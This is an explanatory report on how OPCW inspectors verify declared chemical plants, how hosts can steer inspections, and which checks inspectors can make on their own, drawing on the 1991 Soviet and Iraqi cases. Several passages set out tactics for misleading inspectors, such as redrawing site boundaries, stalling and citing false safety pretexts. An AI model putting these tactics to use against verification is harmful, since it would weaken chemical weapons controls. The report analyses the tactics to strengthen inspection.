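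In practice, inspectors seem to get much more access than this. UKNA tells companies to give inspectors full and unimpeded access to the areas they want to visit, subject to confidentiality concerns, even if that means opening locked buildings or decommissioned plants. The US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the whole plant site as open to inspectors, though access varies by site, and its Host Team leader decides whether each request is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection. The boundary of the plant site also matters under the American approach. If a company has declared only part of a larger complex, it has to explain the boundary to the Host Team before the inspectors arrive, and buildings outside it are not part of the site.

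### Managed access

Managed access is the host's right to shield sensitive items. Its procedures are in Part X and apply to commercial sites through cross-references in Parts VII and IX. Under paragraph 48 of Part X, for example, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

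Under random selective access, another of the listed measures, the host asks the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter. If a site has 20 similar storage buildings and the host lets the team open any four, the team has a 20% chance of choosing the only one that holds something illegal. If three do, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17), or about 51%. The host controls how many buildings the team sees but not which ones, so it would have to clear out all 20 to be sure the team found nothing. That is feasible for drums, given five days' notice, but much harder for reactors and pipework.

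Part X also limits managed access. The host must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights and searches, and it may not use these provisions to hide a breach of the treaty. Where it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to offer an alternative. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

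These limits are awkward to apply to routine inspections because the negotiators wrote them for inspections prompted by an accusation. Under paragraph 49, for example, the host must try to show that a shielded object has no connection with the concerns "raised in the inspection request", but a routine inspection involves no such request or concerns. The sensible reading is that the aims in the inspection mandate take the place of the concerns, so a company that covers a reactor at an OCPF site has to show that it isn't making a Schedule 1 chemical in it. UKNA takes much the same view and warns companies that they must still show that their activities comply with the treaty when they use managed access.

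UKNA also advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will raise suspicions and lead to more requests for information. The prospect of more scrutiny is probably the more effective restraint, since a company that shrouds much of its plant can expect a longer visit.

### When the two sides disagree

In a fictional example, the site plan of Jordi Chemicals omits its Research Section. The inspectors ask where the researchers work, learn that they have a floor in the administration building, and want to see it. The company refuses because the floor contains designs for unreleased products.

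The escorts would probably try to find a compromise first. The Australian office says part of its job is to negotiate with inspectors, either to clarify what the treaty requires or to offer another way of showing compliance. Jordi could clear the desks and let one inspector walk through, or open the doors so that the team could see whether the floor contained fume hoods or only computers. Most disputes presumably end at this stage.

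If access to the research floor were refused, the inspectors could not force their way in. The floor isn't a declared plant, so under Part IX the extent of their access depends on agreement. Under paragraph 51, they can still have the building photographed. If they can't resolve the ambiguity during the inspection, they must notify headquarters immediately and include the open question in their report. The preliminary findings would list it as a pending issue, and the team leader may tell the escorts how seriously it is likely to be classified in the final report.

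The most serious label is "uncertainty", which the OPCW can apply when a team hasn't had enough access to verify that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent. UKNA calls uncertainties very rare but high-profile, because they suggest to all other member states that the inspected country isn't complying. The OPCW's Director-General asks the government for clarification and, if doubts remain, informs the Executive Council, the member states' governing committee. The host government therefore has its own reasons to press the company to cooperate, and in Britain it can threaten prosecution. Inspectors have a stronger position at a Schedule 2 site, because the host must grant access to the rest of the site when the team needs it to resolve an ambiguity.

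Time spent on a dispute during the inspection also comes out of the 24 hours allowed, which can be extended only with the host's consent. The inspectors therefore have good reason to raise contentious requests while the plan is still under discussion, before the 24 hours begin.

The published record shows few open disputes. The Australian office handled an average of four inspections a year from 1997 until it wrote its guide, and none led to an issue requiring further attention. Hosts may open whatever the inspectors want to see, but the record would look the same if inspectors tended not to ask for areas they expected the host to refuse.

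### The site tour and whose time it takes

The tour lets the inspectors compare the site plan with the site. They can see which buildings look busy, which pipes connect which plants, and whether anything is missing from the site plan. The company chooses the route, which affects what the inspectors notice.

In Australia and India, the tour is part of the briefing, and the two together may last no more than three hours. In Britain, the tour takes place after the briefing, once the inspectors have set up their equipment, but the team may skip it and go straight to the plants. American companies give the tour after the inspection has officially begun. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it a "windshield tour", which suggests that the team makes it by car. It includes access to shared facilities such as the laboratory, the warehouse and waste treatment.

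A tour held during the briefing uses the company's three hours, while one held during the inspection uses some of the inspectors' 24. A company that talks for one hour of the briefing can spend up to two showing the inspectors around. Another drawback of the American order is that the team discusses its plan before seeing the site, with only the slides, the map and the declaration to go on.

The American order also has advantages. During an inspection, the inspectors have all their treaty rights, so if they see something odd from the car, they can ask to stop and look. It is less clear that they could insist on this during a tour that is formally part of the briefing, because the inspection hasn't started. And if the tour includes a proper look at the warehouse and the laboratory, the team can count them as inspected.

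### A time budget for one day

NACWC, India's national authority, notes that the 24 hours allowed for an OCPF site don't include report writing. The treaty leaves open whether the hours are consecutive. This matters when the team keeps to the site's working hours, because the working hours in any 24-hour period add up to one working day. An inspection that begins at 11:30 on Tuesday ends at 11:30 on Wednesday, so the team works Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning. If the limit counts only working hours, the team has almost three days.

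Here is what three inspectors could do at Jordi Chemicals if the hours are consecutive. The budget assumes the following:

- The site works from 08:00 to 17:00 and the team takes half an hour for lunch on site, leaving 8.5 working hours.
- The briefing (one hour), the tour (one hour) and the setting-up and planning (half an hour) all take place before the clock starts.
- There are enough escorts for two groups but not three.
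- The times for each area are guesses and include walking and changing into protective equipment.

| Activity | Inspectors | Hours | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plants with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine products, one hour each | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Two other organic plants, half an hour each | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tank yard, warehouse, laboratory, waste water and incinerator, half an hour each | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
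| Production records and other documents, at the same time | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Team meeting and daily report to The Hague | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Following up anything unexpected | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 8.5 | 25.5 |

The visits to the plants and shared facilities take 6.5 hours and run in parallel with the records review. The team would need 15 hours for the same work if it stayed together, so on these assumptions it has to split up or drop something. The schedule also leaves out the inorganic plant, the neighbouring company's area and the research floor, which would have to fit into the last 1.5 hours with any other unfinished work. If the tour took place after the inspection started, as in the United States, only half an hour of that time would be left, unless the tour replaced some of the visits to shared facilities.

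If the 24 hours are working hours, the team has 72 inspector-hours, nearly three times as many, and an hour's tour hardly matters. Published averages suggest that the time available is somewhere in between. The OPCW used 8.3 inspector-days per OCPF inspection in 2024, or about 2.8 days each for a team of three, which is about 23.5 hours at 8.5 hours a day. Subtracting 2.5 hours for the briefing, tour and planning and a full day for writing the preliminary findings leaves about 12.5 hours for the inspection itself. The estimate is rough because the OPCW's figure may include travel days and real teams vary in size, but it fits the Australian office's advice to expect the inspectors for two to three working days.

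### What the report records about the tour and the plan

The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015) replaced a 2011 version to make OCPF reports shorter and more uniform, with more tables and less narrative. UKNA's guide, last revised in 2023 or later, includes the same form for preliminary findings, so the 2015 templates are probably still in use, although parts of the guide are out of date.

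The form's section on the briefing consists of three standard sentences, and the inspectors cross out the words that don't apply. Two cover the briefing and the tour. The team can record the tour as part of either the briefing or the inspection period, so the OPCW evidently accepts both arrangements. The third is "A verbal/written inspection plan was discussed and agreed upon", in which the team can choose only between "verbal" and "written". The form has no standard wording for a plan that the host didn't accept, so the inspectors would have to describe a disagreement under pending issues or in the section on the host's cooperation.

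An annex to the report contains a time log of the team's arrival at the site, the start and end of the briefing, the start of inspection activities, any extension the team requested or received, and the end of the inspection. The tour and the plan have no separate entries. In Britain, where both come between the briefing and the inspection, a reader could work out roughly how long they took together. In Australia, the log would show only the total length of the briefing and tour.

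Another annex gives the name and function of each building and area the inspectors entered. It has no column for areas they asked to see but didn't, and the inspection plan is not among the annexes. OPCW staff who read the report before the next visit therefore can't tell where the team first wanted to go, or what changed after the host commented on the plan, unless the team chose to write about it.

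## How a briefing can steer inspectors' attention

Governments advise companies to use the briefing to influence the inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American companies that the briefing "sets the tone" and lets them propose a way to demonstrate compliance that burdens their operations less. The Bureau's handbook recommends routes that avoid sensitive areas, along with a practice it calls "hide in place". The handbook doesn't define the phrase, but pairs it with planning routes and presentations so as not to "bring attention to the equipment or area of concern".

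Steering means influencing where inspectors look or how they interpret what they see, whether or not anyone intends to deceive them. Companies have good reasons for it. A manufacturer may not want to show international inspectors an unusual reactor design that it spent years developing. In the United States, some sites also hold military technology that the law forbids them to show to foreigners. A planned route keeps inspectors away from dangerous work and lets the rest of the plant keep operating. Under American rules, officials protect only the confidential information that a company has identified, so a company that is unsure whether something is sensitive will probably say that it is.

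UKNA's warning that routine shielding makes inspectors suspicious applies mainly to measures they can see. An inspector who sees a sheet over a reactor can ask what is underneath, but has nothing to ask about if the company leaves the reactor uncovered and takes the team round the other side of the building. Choosing the route this way therefore hides a trade secret or a treaty violation better than a sheet does, and it arouses no suspicion.

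The Bureau partly offsets this by also advising that the tour include every part of the declared plant site, including undeclared plants, with an explanation of what each building is for. A company can follow this advice and still protect a sensitive area by driving past a building without stopping. Where the two aims conflict, the company and the Host Team decide before the inspectors arrive which one takes priority.

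### Where the site ends

A company can steer an inspection years in advance by choosing the boundary of the plant site it declares. The treaty defines a plant site by "operational control" but, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives no criterion for who has that control. The Bureau suggests looking at who is responsible for the budget, profits, production planning and decisions. The boundary is usually the fence or the property line, but a company with several independent business units in one complex can declare only the part that a particular unit operates.

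Drawing a declared site's boundary according to which firm runs each part is often the only sensible approach, because many chemical complexes house several firms, and one firm can't open another's laboratory to inspectors. But suppose the fictional Jordi Chemicals wanted to keep inspectors out of its research floor. It could transfer the researchers to a subsidiary with its own manager and budget, and leave them at the same desks. The declared site would then end at a corridor, and inspectors on a routine visit would have no clear right to go further.

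American companies have to justify the boundary with official documents. That would expose a boundary invented the week before, but a properly registered subsidiary would have genuine papers. The Bureau also recommends giving the declared area a different name from the complex, so that inspectors know before they arrive that the site covers only part of the fenced complex. Shared facilities are harder to exclude because the American definition of a plant includes common infrastructure "whether or not controlled by this operator". A waste treatment unit that serves both Jordi and its subsidiary would therefore seem to be open to inspection, and the subsidiary's waste would pass through it.

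### Route, order and time

The route determines what inspectors see without asking. A company might avoid a building because a crane is working next to it, or because the building has a row of new extraction vents that would prompt questions. In a building with several floors, the company can show only the ground floor, and the team will probably record the building as visited.

The order of visits matters because the inspection is short. Without refusing access, a company that wanted to keep inspectors away from its pilot plant could say that the manager is free from three o'clock on the last afternoon, when the team will be short of time and thinking about its report. Inspectors couldn't tell from that statement alone whether the manager really was busy until then.

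Even with a time limit on the briefing, inspectors can lose time putting on protective clothing, walking between buildings, waiting for someone to find a key, and eating. UKNA asks companies to provide lunch on site because the team works more efficiently if it doesn't have to leave. Delays at most companies are probably innocent, since the staff have never hosted an inspection before, but inspectors would find it hard to tell from a single visit whether a company was disorganised or obstructive.

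### Explaining warning signs in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 14 possible signs of Schedule 1 work. Besides the guards, alarms and protective equipment already mentioned, they include blast protection, enclosed control rooms, spray systems for chemical releases, medical facilities prepared for exposure to warfare agents, and a location near government installations instead of homes. The Bureau advises companies to point out to inspectors which signs are absent, and recognises that they may have to explain any that are present.

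This is useful to an inspector from a country where chemical plants have lower fences and fewer alarms. But the absence of a sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone making a few kilograms of nerve agent inside a commercial plant would want it to look like any other and would do without conspicuous security such as guard dogs. The signs that are hardest to avoid, such as gas monitors and corrosion-resistant equipment, also have the most ordinary explanations.

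A briefing can explain what inspectors will see before they see it. An inspector who sees a blast wall without an explanation wonders what it is for and asks. An inspector who has already been told its purpose may be less likely to ask. In accounting research on how managers explain things that look bad, Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, distinguish excuses, which make an act seem unintentional, from justifications, which make it seem appropriate. A chemical company could excuse missing material by citing a faulty meter, or justify expensive alloy by citing a corrosive process. Either explanation may be true, and an inspector can check them by examining the meter's calibration records or asking what the corrosive ingredient is.

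### Choosing who speaks

UKNA recommends that companies appoint one liaison officer and have people on hand who know the areas to be visited, such as plant and laboratory managers. This saves time and prevents confusion. It also means that fewer people talk to inspectors, so inspectors are less likely to hear different answers to the same question, which they can learn a lot from.

A dishonest company could choose a presenter who doesn't know what it is hiding. A site manager who has never heard of the pilot plant's night shifts can sincerely deny them, so the manager's sincerity doesn't show that the denial is true. Even a country's leader can be misled by officials. The journalist David Hoffman published Soviet leadership papers from 1989 and 1990 about a secret biological weapons programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, concludes from a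 memo to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that officials lied about the programme to one another and to him.

### Offering a ready-made way to check the figures

American companies with Schedule 2 chemicals can use a method that the Bureau of Industry and Security developed. The company first explains how its staff record data and how it calculated its declaration. It then arranges its records so that inspectors can move quickly from the yearly totals to individual batch sheets. Inspectors usually ask to see a selection of these sheets. The company also provides a mass balance for the current year and the previous three. This helps inspectors a great deal, because they have only a few days and can't learn a company's bookkeeping in that time.

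Inspectors may check the company's calculations and miss whatever those calculations leave out. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* describes the same problem in auditing. When a company's method omits something, an auditor who tests the figure by following that method will find that everything agrees, because the test has the same omission. Similarly, if a batch was never entered in the plant's database, inspectors who use the database to select batch sheets will find those sheets correct and miss the unrecorded batch.

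The Bureau's own page contains an accidental example of a check that can balance even when some of a chemical is missing. The Bureau tells companies to check consumption by comparing opening stock plus the amount consumed with the amount consumed plus closing stock. The amount consumed cancels out, and the amount received doesn't appear. Suppose a company begins and ends the year with 12 tonnes, receives 90, uses 40 in its products and diverts 50. The correct calculation compares 102 tonnes (12 + 90) with 52 (40 + 12) and shows that 50 are missing. The printed one compares 52 with 52 and shows no loss. This is almost certainly a slip, and trained inspectors would notice it.

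Host countries also differ on how much checking is enough. UKNA tells British companies that inspectors will need to do a mass balance at Schedule 3 sites. The Bureau says that mass balances aren't necessary there and that spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports "should suffice", so an American company that offers only a few logs is following official advice.

### Evidence from auditors

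Like inspectors, auditors have to check figures that come from the company they are examining. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?*, tested what happens when auditors see those figures too early. The participants were 61 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average, and 59 of them finished.

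The auditors had to judge a fictional manufacturer's gross profit. The company reported $20 million, 15% more than the year before, but this was $1 million too high because managers had not adjusted its standard costs (preset estimates) to the actual ones. Everyone first estimated what the profit should be from three years of earlier accounts. While they did this, 31 of the auditors could see the company's own figure and the other 28 could not. Both groups then received the same company figures, five possible causes of the increase (two innocent and three errors), and the results of one audit test for each cause.

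| | Saw the company's figure first | Estimated without it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 31 | 28 |
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| First rating of the company's figure (10 = reasonably stated) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Rated the decisive test as most relevant | 6 | 16 |
| Identified the true cause | 4 (13%) | 15 (54%) |

The earlier accounts pointed to a profit of between $18 million and $18.8 million, so the auditors who saw the reported figure had moved most of the way towards it. Seeing it also affected how they read the evidence. Only two of the six in that group who recognised the decisive test named the right cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group. Pike and colleagues explain this by "selective accessibility", the idea that seeing a number brings to mind facts that fit it, and that those facts then dominate later thinking.

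In earlier experiments, auditors who knew the company's figure asked for additional information as often as those who didn't. If the same is true of inspectors, a briefing can steer a team by changing how it interprets the answers, even if the team still asks plenty of questions.

The study used one case and a small sample of auditors from a single firm, and it showed them a figure rather than an explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about briefings. Inspectors also look at pipes and vessels, which may correct a wrong impression more quickly than a spreadsheet does. But they can't avoid seeing the company's figures first, because the declaration is the reason for the visit. The ranges in an OCPF declaration are at least too wide to pull an estimate very far.

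Auditors discount explanations that come from the client. In *The Effect of Client vs. Decision Aid as a Source of Explanations*, researchers gave auditors an explanation that was too weak to account for a change in the figures. The auditors rated it as more adequate when they believed it came from a decision aid (a tool that suggests possible causes) than from the client. So it seems to matter whether people remember whose account they are hearing. A company's account may gain undeserved authority when it is presented on a government template with a government official sitting beside the presenter.

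### The visits to Soviet biological sites in 1991

The best-documented case of hosts steering inspectors involves a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an agency with a civilian cover. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. After the United States and Britain protested, the Soviet government agreed to let a joint team from the two countries visit four institutes over two weeks in January 1991.

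Both sides have given accounts of the visits. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, was the host, and he described them in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) after moving to the United States. Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* is an interview with the leader of the British group. The two accounts agree on most points but are not quite independent, since Alibek had a reunion with some of the visitors at his house in 1998. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), a chapter by the British biological weapons expert David Kelly, adds that the long negotiations before the visits gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

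The hosts began by using up the visitors' time. They told the bus driver not to hurry, and he drove so slowly to the first institute that Alibek thought they were lost. The institute's director talked about his research for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, which left only a few hours for the inspection. Alibek had also told the institutes to stock up on vodka and cognac. Davis remembers "endless speeches about not very much", a strict schedule, and hosts who insisted on taking any photographs themselves. By the second institute, at Obolensk, the visitors had realized that the hosts were stalling, and they refused the sandwiches to save time for the inspection.

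At Obolensk, the director told the visitors that they were free to see anything, but that if they entered certain laboratories they might have to spend two weeks in quarantine, which was as long as the whole trip. The institute did have such a rule, but it was unnecessary on this occasion because Alibek had ordered staff to disinfect the place beforehand. By his account, the visitors could have walked through in shirtsleeves, but they didn't know that. According to Kelly, the hosts used quarantine to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. Hosts at a chemical plant could use safety rules in the same way, by citing a genuine rule when the hazard is absent and checking would take more time than the inspectors have.

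Davis had brought a map and pointed to a building that his hosts didn't want him to see. It contained a chamber for testing how explosions spread germs. The guide couldn't find the key and then said that the light bulb was broken. When Davis took out a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed his hand and wouldn't let go. Once Davis got some light, he saw dents in the steel and asked what had caused them. His hosts told him that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. Alibek and Handelman explain that the staff had instructions to admit the explosions instead and say that they were testing defences, which would have been much harder to disprove.

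At Koltsovo in Siberia, the team saw fermenters bigger than any that a Western drug company would use for vaccines, but the hosts kept the team on the ground floor of a building where scientists worked on smallpox, Ebola and Marburg viruses upstairs. When the visitors asked to take samples, Alibek offered to request permission but warned that they would have to wait for an answer, and they dropped the request. Davis's part of the team did reach the smallpox work, but the tour then stopped for about an hour while the hosts made telephone calls. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted they were researching smallpox and that senior officials then contradicted them. At the last stop, in Leningrad, staff said that a machine for milling germs into powder was for grinding salt.

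None of this convinced the visitors. Davis told Alibek over dinner that the team didn't believe a word, and according to Hoffman the experts came home more suspicious than before. They had become so wary that when bad weather forced their plane to land at Sverdlovsk, they thought it was another trick. But the steering did prevent them from collecting proof. Kelly writes that the team had no time to investigate the main issues in detail, couldn't work with documents, and argued with the hosts over samples. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian government gave the United Nations a declaration that, as The Spectator (1993) reported, confirmed weapons research at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, three of the four places the team had visited.

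The boundary became a problem on later visits. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits with "unlimited access", sampling and interviews, according to a communiqué quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992). When American and British teams went to Russia in 1993 and 1994, two of the sites, Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their locations with other organisations that worried the visitors. The Russians defined each site by its legal status, not by its geography or function, so most of what was next door stayed out of reach. They offered access to neighbouring sites only if the visitors gave up others. Even so, Kelly reports that visitors to Berdsk, Omutninsk and a third site, Pokrov, found hardened production buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Such features are harder to explain away than a locked door, because an animal vaccine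 plant has no obvious need for blast-resistant walls.

A company at a declared chemical plant has far fewer resources than the Soviet state had. But unlike a routine OPCW team, the 1991 team had a defector's description of the programme and a map that Alibek believed came from satellite photographs, and it expected to be lied to. A team with a one-page declaration and no particular suspicion might have accepted the quarantine rule, and would not have known which building to point at.

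### Iraq and Al Hakam

The other case also comes from a special regime. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and set up a Special Commission to inspect it. Iraq told the inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam produced animal feed. In 1995 it admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin there, and the commission supervised the plant's demolition the following year. The evidence against Iraq's account came largely from outside the plant. The commission learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used.

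Iraq also steered inspectors by leaving sites off its declarations, so they received no briefings on those sites. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) reports that the commission was regularly monitoring 86 biological sites and had made more than 150 visits to them in six months. In April 1997 its resident team was still finding sites with relevant equipment that Iraq should have declared. Some of these omissions may have been careless, but Iraq had little excuse six years into the process.

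Pearson also writes that many of the chief inspectors for biological weapons came from the United States and Britain, and that Iraq handled dangerous organisms differently from either country. The commission had to learn what was normal in Iraq before it could judge whether a practice was suspicious. Until then, inspectors had no good way of knowing whether an Iraqi host who said "we do things differently here" was telling the truth.

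### The record at declared chemical plants

The official guides and statistics from Britain, Australia and the United States describe no case of a company deceiving OPCW inspectors at a declared industrial plant. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because inspection reports are confidential, a successful deception would not appear in them, and a government that discovered one at home would have little reason to publicise it.

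The OPCW's categories for inspection findings would not show whether a company had misdeclared something deliberately. UKNA says that small differences between the declaration and what inspectors find are common, especially at OCPF sites, and usually concern things like the address, the number of plants or the product codes. The team marks these "gather further information", and the company corrects them in its next declaration. More serious errors, such as a plant that the company failed to declare, undeclared work with scheduled chemicals, or production figures that are badly wrong, become an "issue requiring further attention". UKNA describes the worldwide number of these each year as relatively low. The label covers inaccuracies and omissions whatever their cause, so it would apply both to a plant that a company forgot to declare and to one that it deliberately left out.

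## What inspectors can check for themselves

The OPCW's report form for an OCPF site has one column for declared facts and another for "verified" facts, where the team writes "as declared" or a correction. The entry looks the same whether an inspector measured something or read it on a sheet the company printed that morning. An independent check, meaning a test whose result the company can't choose or prepare, gives better evidence.

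The table lists the main claims of a briefing alongside the checks that the OPCW, UKNA and the Bureau of Industry and Security tell companies to expect.

| Claim in the briefing | How inspectors check it | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location and address | GPS reading; registration papers | Inspectors take the reading; the company hands over the papers |
| Boundary of the site | Tour with the site plan in hand; official documents on who operates what | The company, apart from what inspectors see |
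| Owner or operator | Company registration, permits, certificates, lease, tax or telephone bill | Outside bodies issue the papers; the company hands them over |
| Number of plants | Visits to the plants, compared with the site plan | Inspectors count; the company draws the plan |
| Product groups | Catalogues, brochures, website, safety data sheets | The company |
| Production range | Production database, batch sheets, purchase and dispatch records | The company; inspectors choose some of the months |
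| No Schedule 1 chemicals | Full list of chemicals on site; visits to look for signs; occasionally samples | The company writes the list; inspectors do the rest |

The company helps produce the evidence in every row. For the last row, which matters most, the OPCW's standard document is a complete list of the chemicals handled on site. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests also searching the company's database for the registry numbers of Schedule 1 chemicals. A company that made sarin would leave it out of both the list and the database.

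The list is still useful because it commits the company to specific claims. An inspector can read the label on any drum in the warehouse and look for it on the list, and the company needs to explain any drum that isn't listed.

### Which company papers deserve more trust

Some of these papers are much harder to falsify than others. To prove ownership, UKNA suggests registration documents, rental agreements, a council tax bill or a telephone bill. A telephone company has no stake in an OPCW inspection, and it sent the bill long before anyone announced one. Ownership is therefore easy to establish, though inspectors probably seldom doubted it.

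A company writes its own catalogues, but it writes them for customers and would lose sales by leaving out a main product. A catalogue is therefore decent evidence of what the company sells, but it is no evidence about products the company doesn't sell openly.

Production records are the largest body of evidence. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, inspectors at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites may review the monthly records for the previous calendar year, then the daily records for months they choose. They may extrapolate from those months to the whole year. The choice of months is the part of the check that the company doesn't control, so it doesn't know in advance which daily records to prepare.

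Suppose that one of Jordi Chemicals' plants has declared between 200 and 1,000 tonnes for the year, and that the inspectors pick March and September. The daily sheets add up to 31 tonnes for March and 35 for September, an average of 33, which gives 396 tonnes for the year. Two months of records are a fairly good check on the declared range, because the true figure would have to be about half or two and a half times that estimate to fall outside it.

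These checks establish little else. If the plant made five tonnes of an illegal chemical over a weekend in June, inspectors who chose two months of records at random from twelve would include June only 17% of the time, and they would find the batch only if someone had recorded it. Adding five tonnes to 396 would not move the plant out of its declared range either. So the checks work best for confirming the production range, which a dishonest company would have no need to falsify.

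Inspectors can do better by starting from an object instead of the database. They can choose a drum in the warehouse and ask for its batch sheet, or choose a delivery of a phosphorus compound and ask which batches used it up. UKNA's list for OCPF sites includes the records this would need: raw-material purchases and use, dispatches, maintenance and downtime, and waste. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds utility reports. Different departments of the company keep these records for different reasons, and a forger would have to make them agree. For example, steam use should be low in a month when the plant was shut for maintenance.

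Some of the most useful records may be ones that nobody prepared for the inspection. UKNA tells companies that inspectors may examine relevant records as they move around the site, so an inspector can read the log sheet beside a reactor and later compare it with the version in the office. In Britain the main review of records follows the physical inspection. By then the inspectors have seen the plant, which helps them understand the records, but they have little time left to go back if they have questions.

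### Position readings, measurements and the plant itself

An OPCW team's standard equipment for an industrial site is modest. The Australian office's list includes a portable GPS receiver, a camera, a tape measure, a computer, seals, and a monitor for flammable, explosive or bad air.

A GPS reading at the point the company suggests confirms only that point's position. To test the boundary, inspectors would have to take readings at the corners of the fence and compare the distances between them with the site plan. On a site of 120 by 60 metres, like the one in Sweden's specimen briefing, inspectors using a receiver accurate to a few metres could detect that a plan left out a strip 40 metres wide.

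Inspectors can check individual buildings with a tape measure. If a building is 30 metres long outside and its rooms add up to 24 metres inside, the company has to explain the six-metre difference. Thick walls and stairwells usually account for a metre or two.

Inspectors also learn a lot by looking at the equipment, because a company with five days' notice can rewrite a label or move some drums but can't easily replace a reactor and its pipework. The Australian office's list of inspectable items includes the feed lines from storage to the reaction vessel, with their valves and flow meters, and the exhaust ducts, filters and scrubbers (devices that wash gases out of air). UKNA says inspectors will also want the number and capacity of the corrosion-resistant reactors. An inspector can follow a feed line from tank to reactor. If the briefing described a plant that makes a single product, and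 the reactor is connected to six tanks, the description was at best incomplete.

Inspectors can use the air monitor to check a company's safety claims, but only about hazards the monitor can detect. If a company closes a room because of flammable vapour, for example, the team can test the air, at least from the doorway, provided the site's rules allow the monitor to be on.

Visual inspection shows mostly what a plant can do. A multipurpose reactor looks the same the week after making a pesticide as it would the week after making a nerve agent precursor.

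### Earlier reports, public sources and satellite images

If the OPCW has visited a site before, the previous report is the one detailed account that the company can't revise. The OPCW's report form has space for each plant's reactions, equipment, structure and mode of operation, so a plant that has switched from continuous to batch production since the last visit will stand out. An annex lists the buildings that the earlier team entered. The best use of an old report is probably to compare this list with the site plan to find buildings that nobody from the OPCW has ever entered.

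Earlier reports are limited as evidence because they draw partly on the company's own briefings. The Australian office says that the briefing provides "critical input" to the preliminary findings, so parts of the old report will repeat what the company said last time. If this year's briefing agrees with the report of five years ago, inspectors may only be comparing two accounts from the company.

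Public registers are more independent, since a team can consult many of them from The Hague without telling the company. Suppose Jordi Chemicals had moved its researchers into a subsidiary, so that the declared site ended at a corridor. In Britain, Companies House, the public register of firms, would list the subsidiary's directors, address and date of creation. If the subsidiary had been created shortly before the site was declared, the inspectors would have reason to ask about the corridor, though they would have no clear right to enter it.

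Inspectors could use satellite images in the same way. The aerial view in a briefing normally comes from the company, because the OPCW asks it to show one and the Australian office suggests aerial photographs. The guides for companies don't mention inspectors bringing their own images. The treaty's general rules don't prevent a team from looking at a commercial image before travelling, and even a poor one would show a building missing from the site plan or a structure added since the last inspection. The map that the British visitors took to Obolensk in 1991 gave them a building to ask about before their hosts had spoken. An image can't show what happens under a roof, and seeing a building outside the declared site doesn't make it part of the site.

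### Sampling

Sampling comes closest to an independent check on the claim that a site has no Schedule 1 chemicals. UKNA says that the OPCW uses it only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites and sometimes at the others. It works as follows:

1. The OPCW sends the equipment directly to the plant and usually adds two inspectors to the team. The company therefore learns of the sampling when it learns of the inspection.
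2. The team agrees with the company and the escorts where and when to sample.
3. Company staff take the samples while inspectors watch. Inspectors may take them only if the host has agreed in advance.
4. The team analyses the samples on site where it can, with its own equipment, in a laboratory of about 20 square metres. The instruments may have to run overnight.
5. If the team considers it necessary, samples go to at least two laboratories that the OPCW has designated. The host may keep a portion or a duplicate of each sample.

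The laboratories have to pass the OPCW's proficiency tests to keep their status, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. By this point the company has no influence over the result, but it had some earlier, through the advance notice it received and the talks about where to sample. It has days to clean a reactor, and cleaning probably works better on smooth steel than on seals, drains and sludge. Waste treatment is therefore an attractive place to sample. It also collects traces from many buildings, though it dilutes them.

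A positive result contradicts a briefing only if the company can't account for the chemical. In rare cases, a reaction produces small amounts of a scheduled chemical as an unavoidable by-product. The OPCW may then ask about the basic chemistry to see whether it could have produced the chemical that the instrument detected. The team also uses the form to report any false positives and how it ruled them out. A negative result applies only to the places that the team sampled.

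The analysis tests only for scheduled chemicals, but other toxic chemicals can also be used as weapons. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people. Epibatidine is on none of the three schedules, so a site that made it could truthfully say in its briefing that it had no scheduled chemicals, and a test for scheduled chemicals would be negative.

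### The rights behind the checks

Inspectors can't perform most of these checks alone. The checks depend on rights in Part II of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, and inspectors exercise nearly all of those rights through the host.

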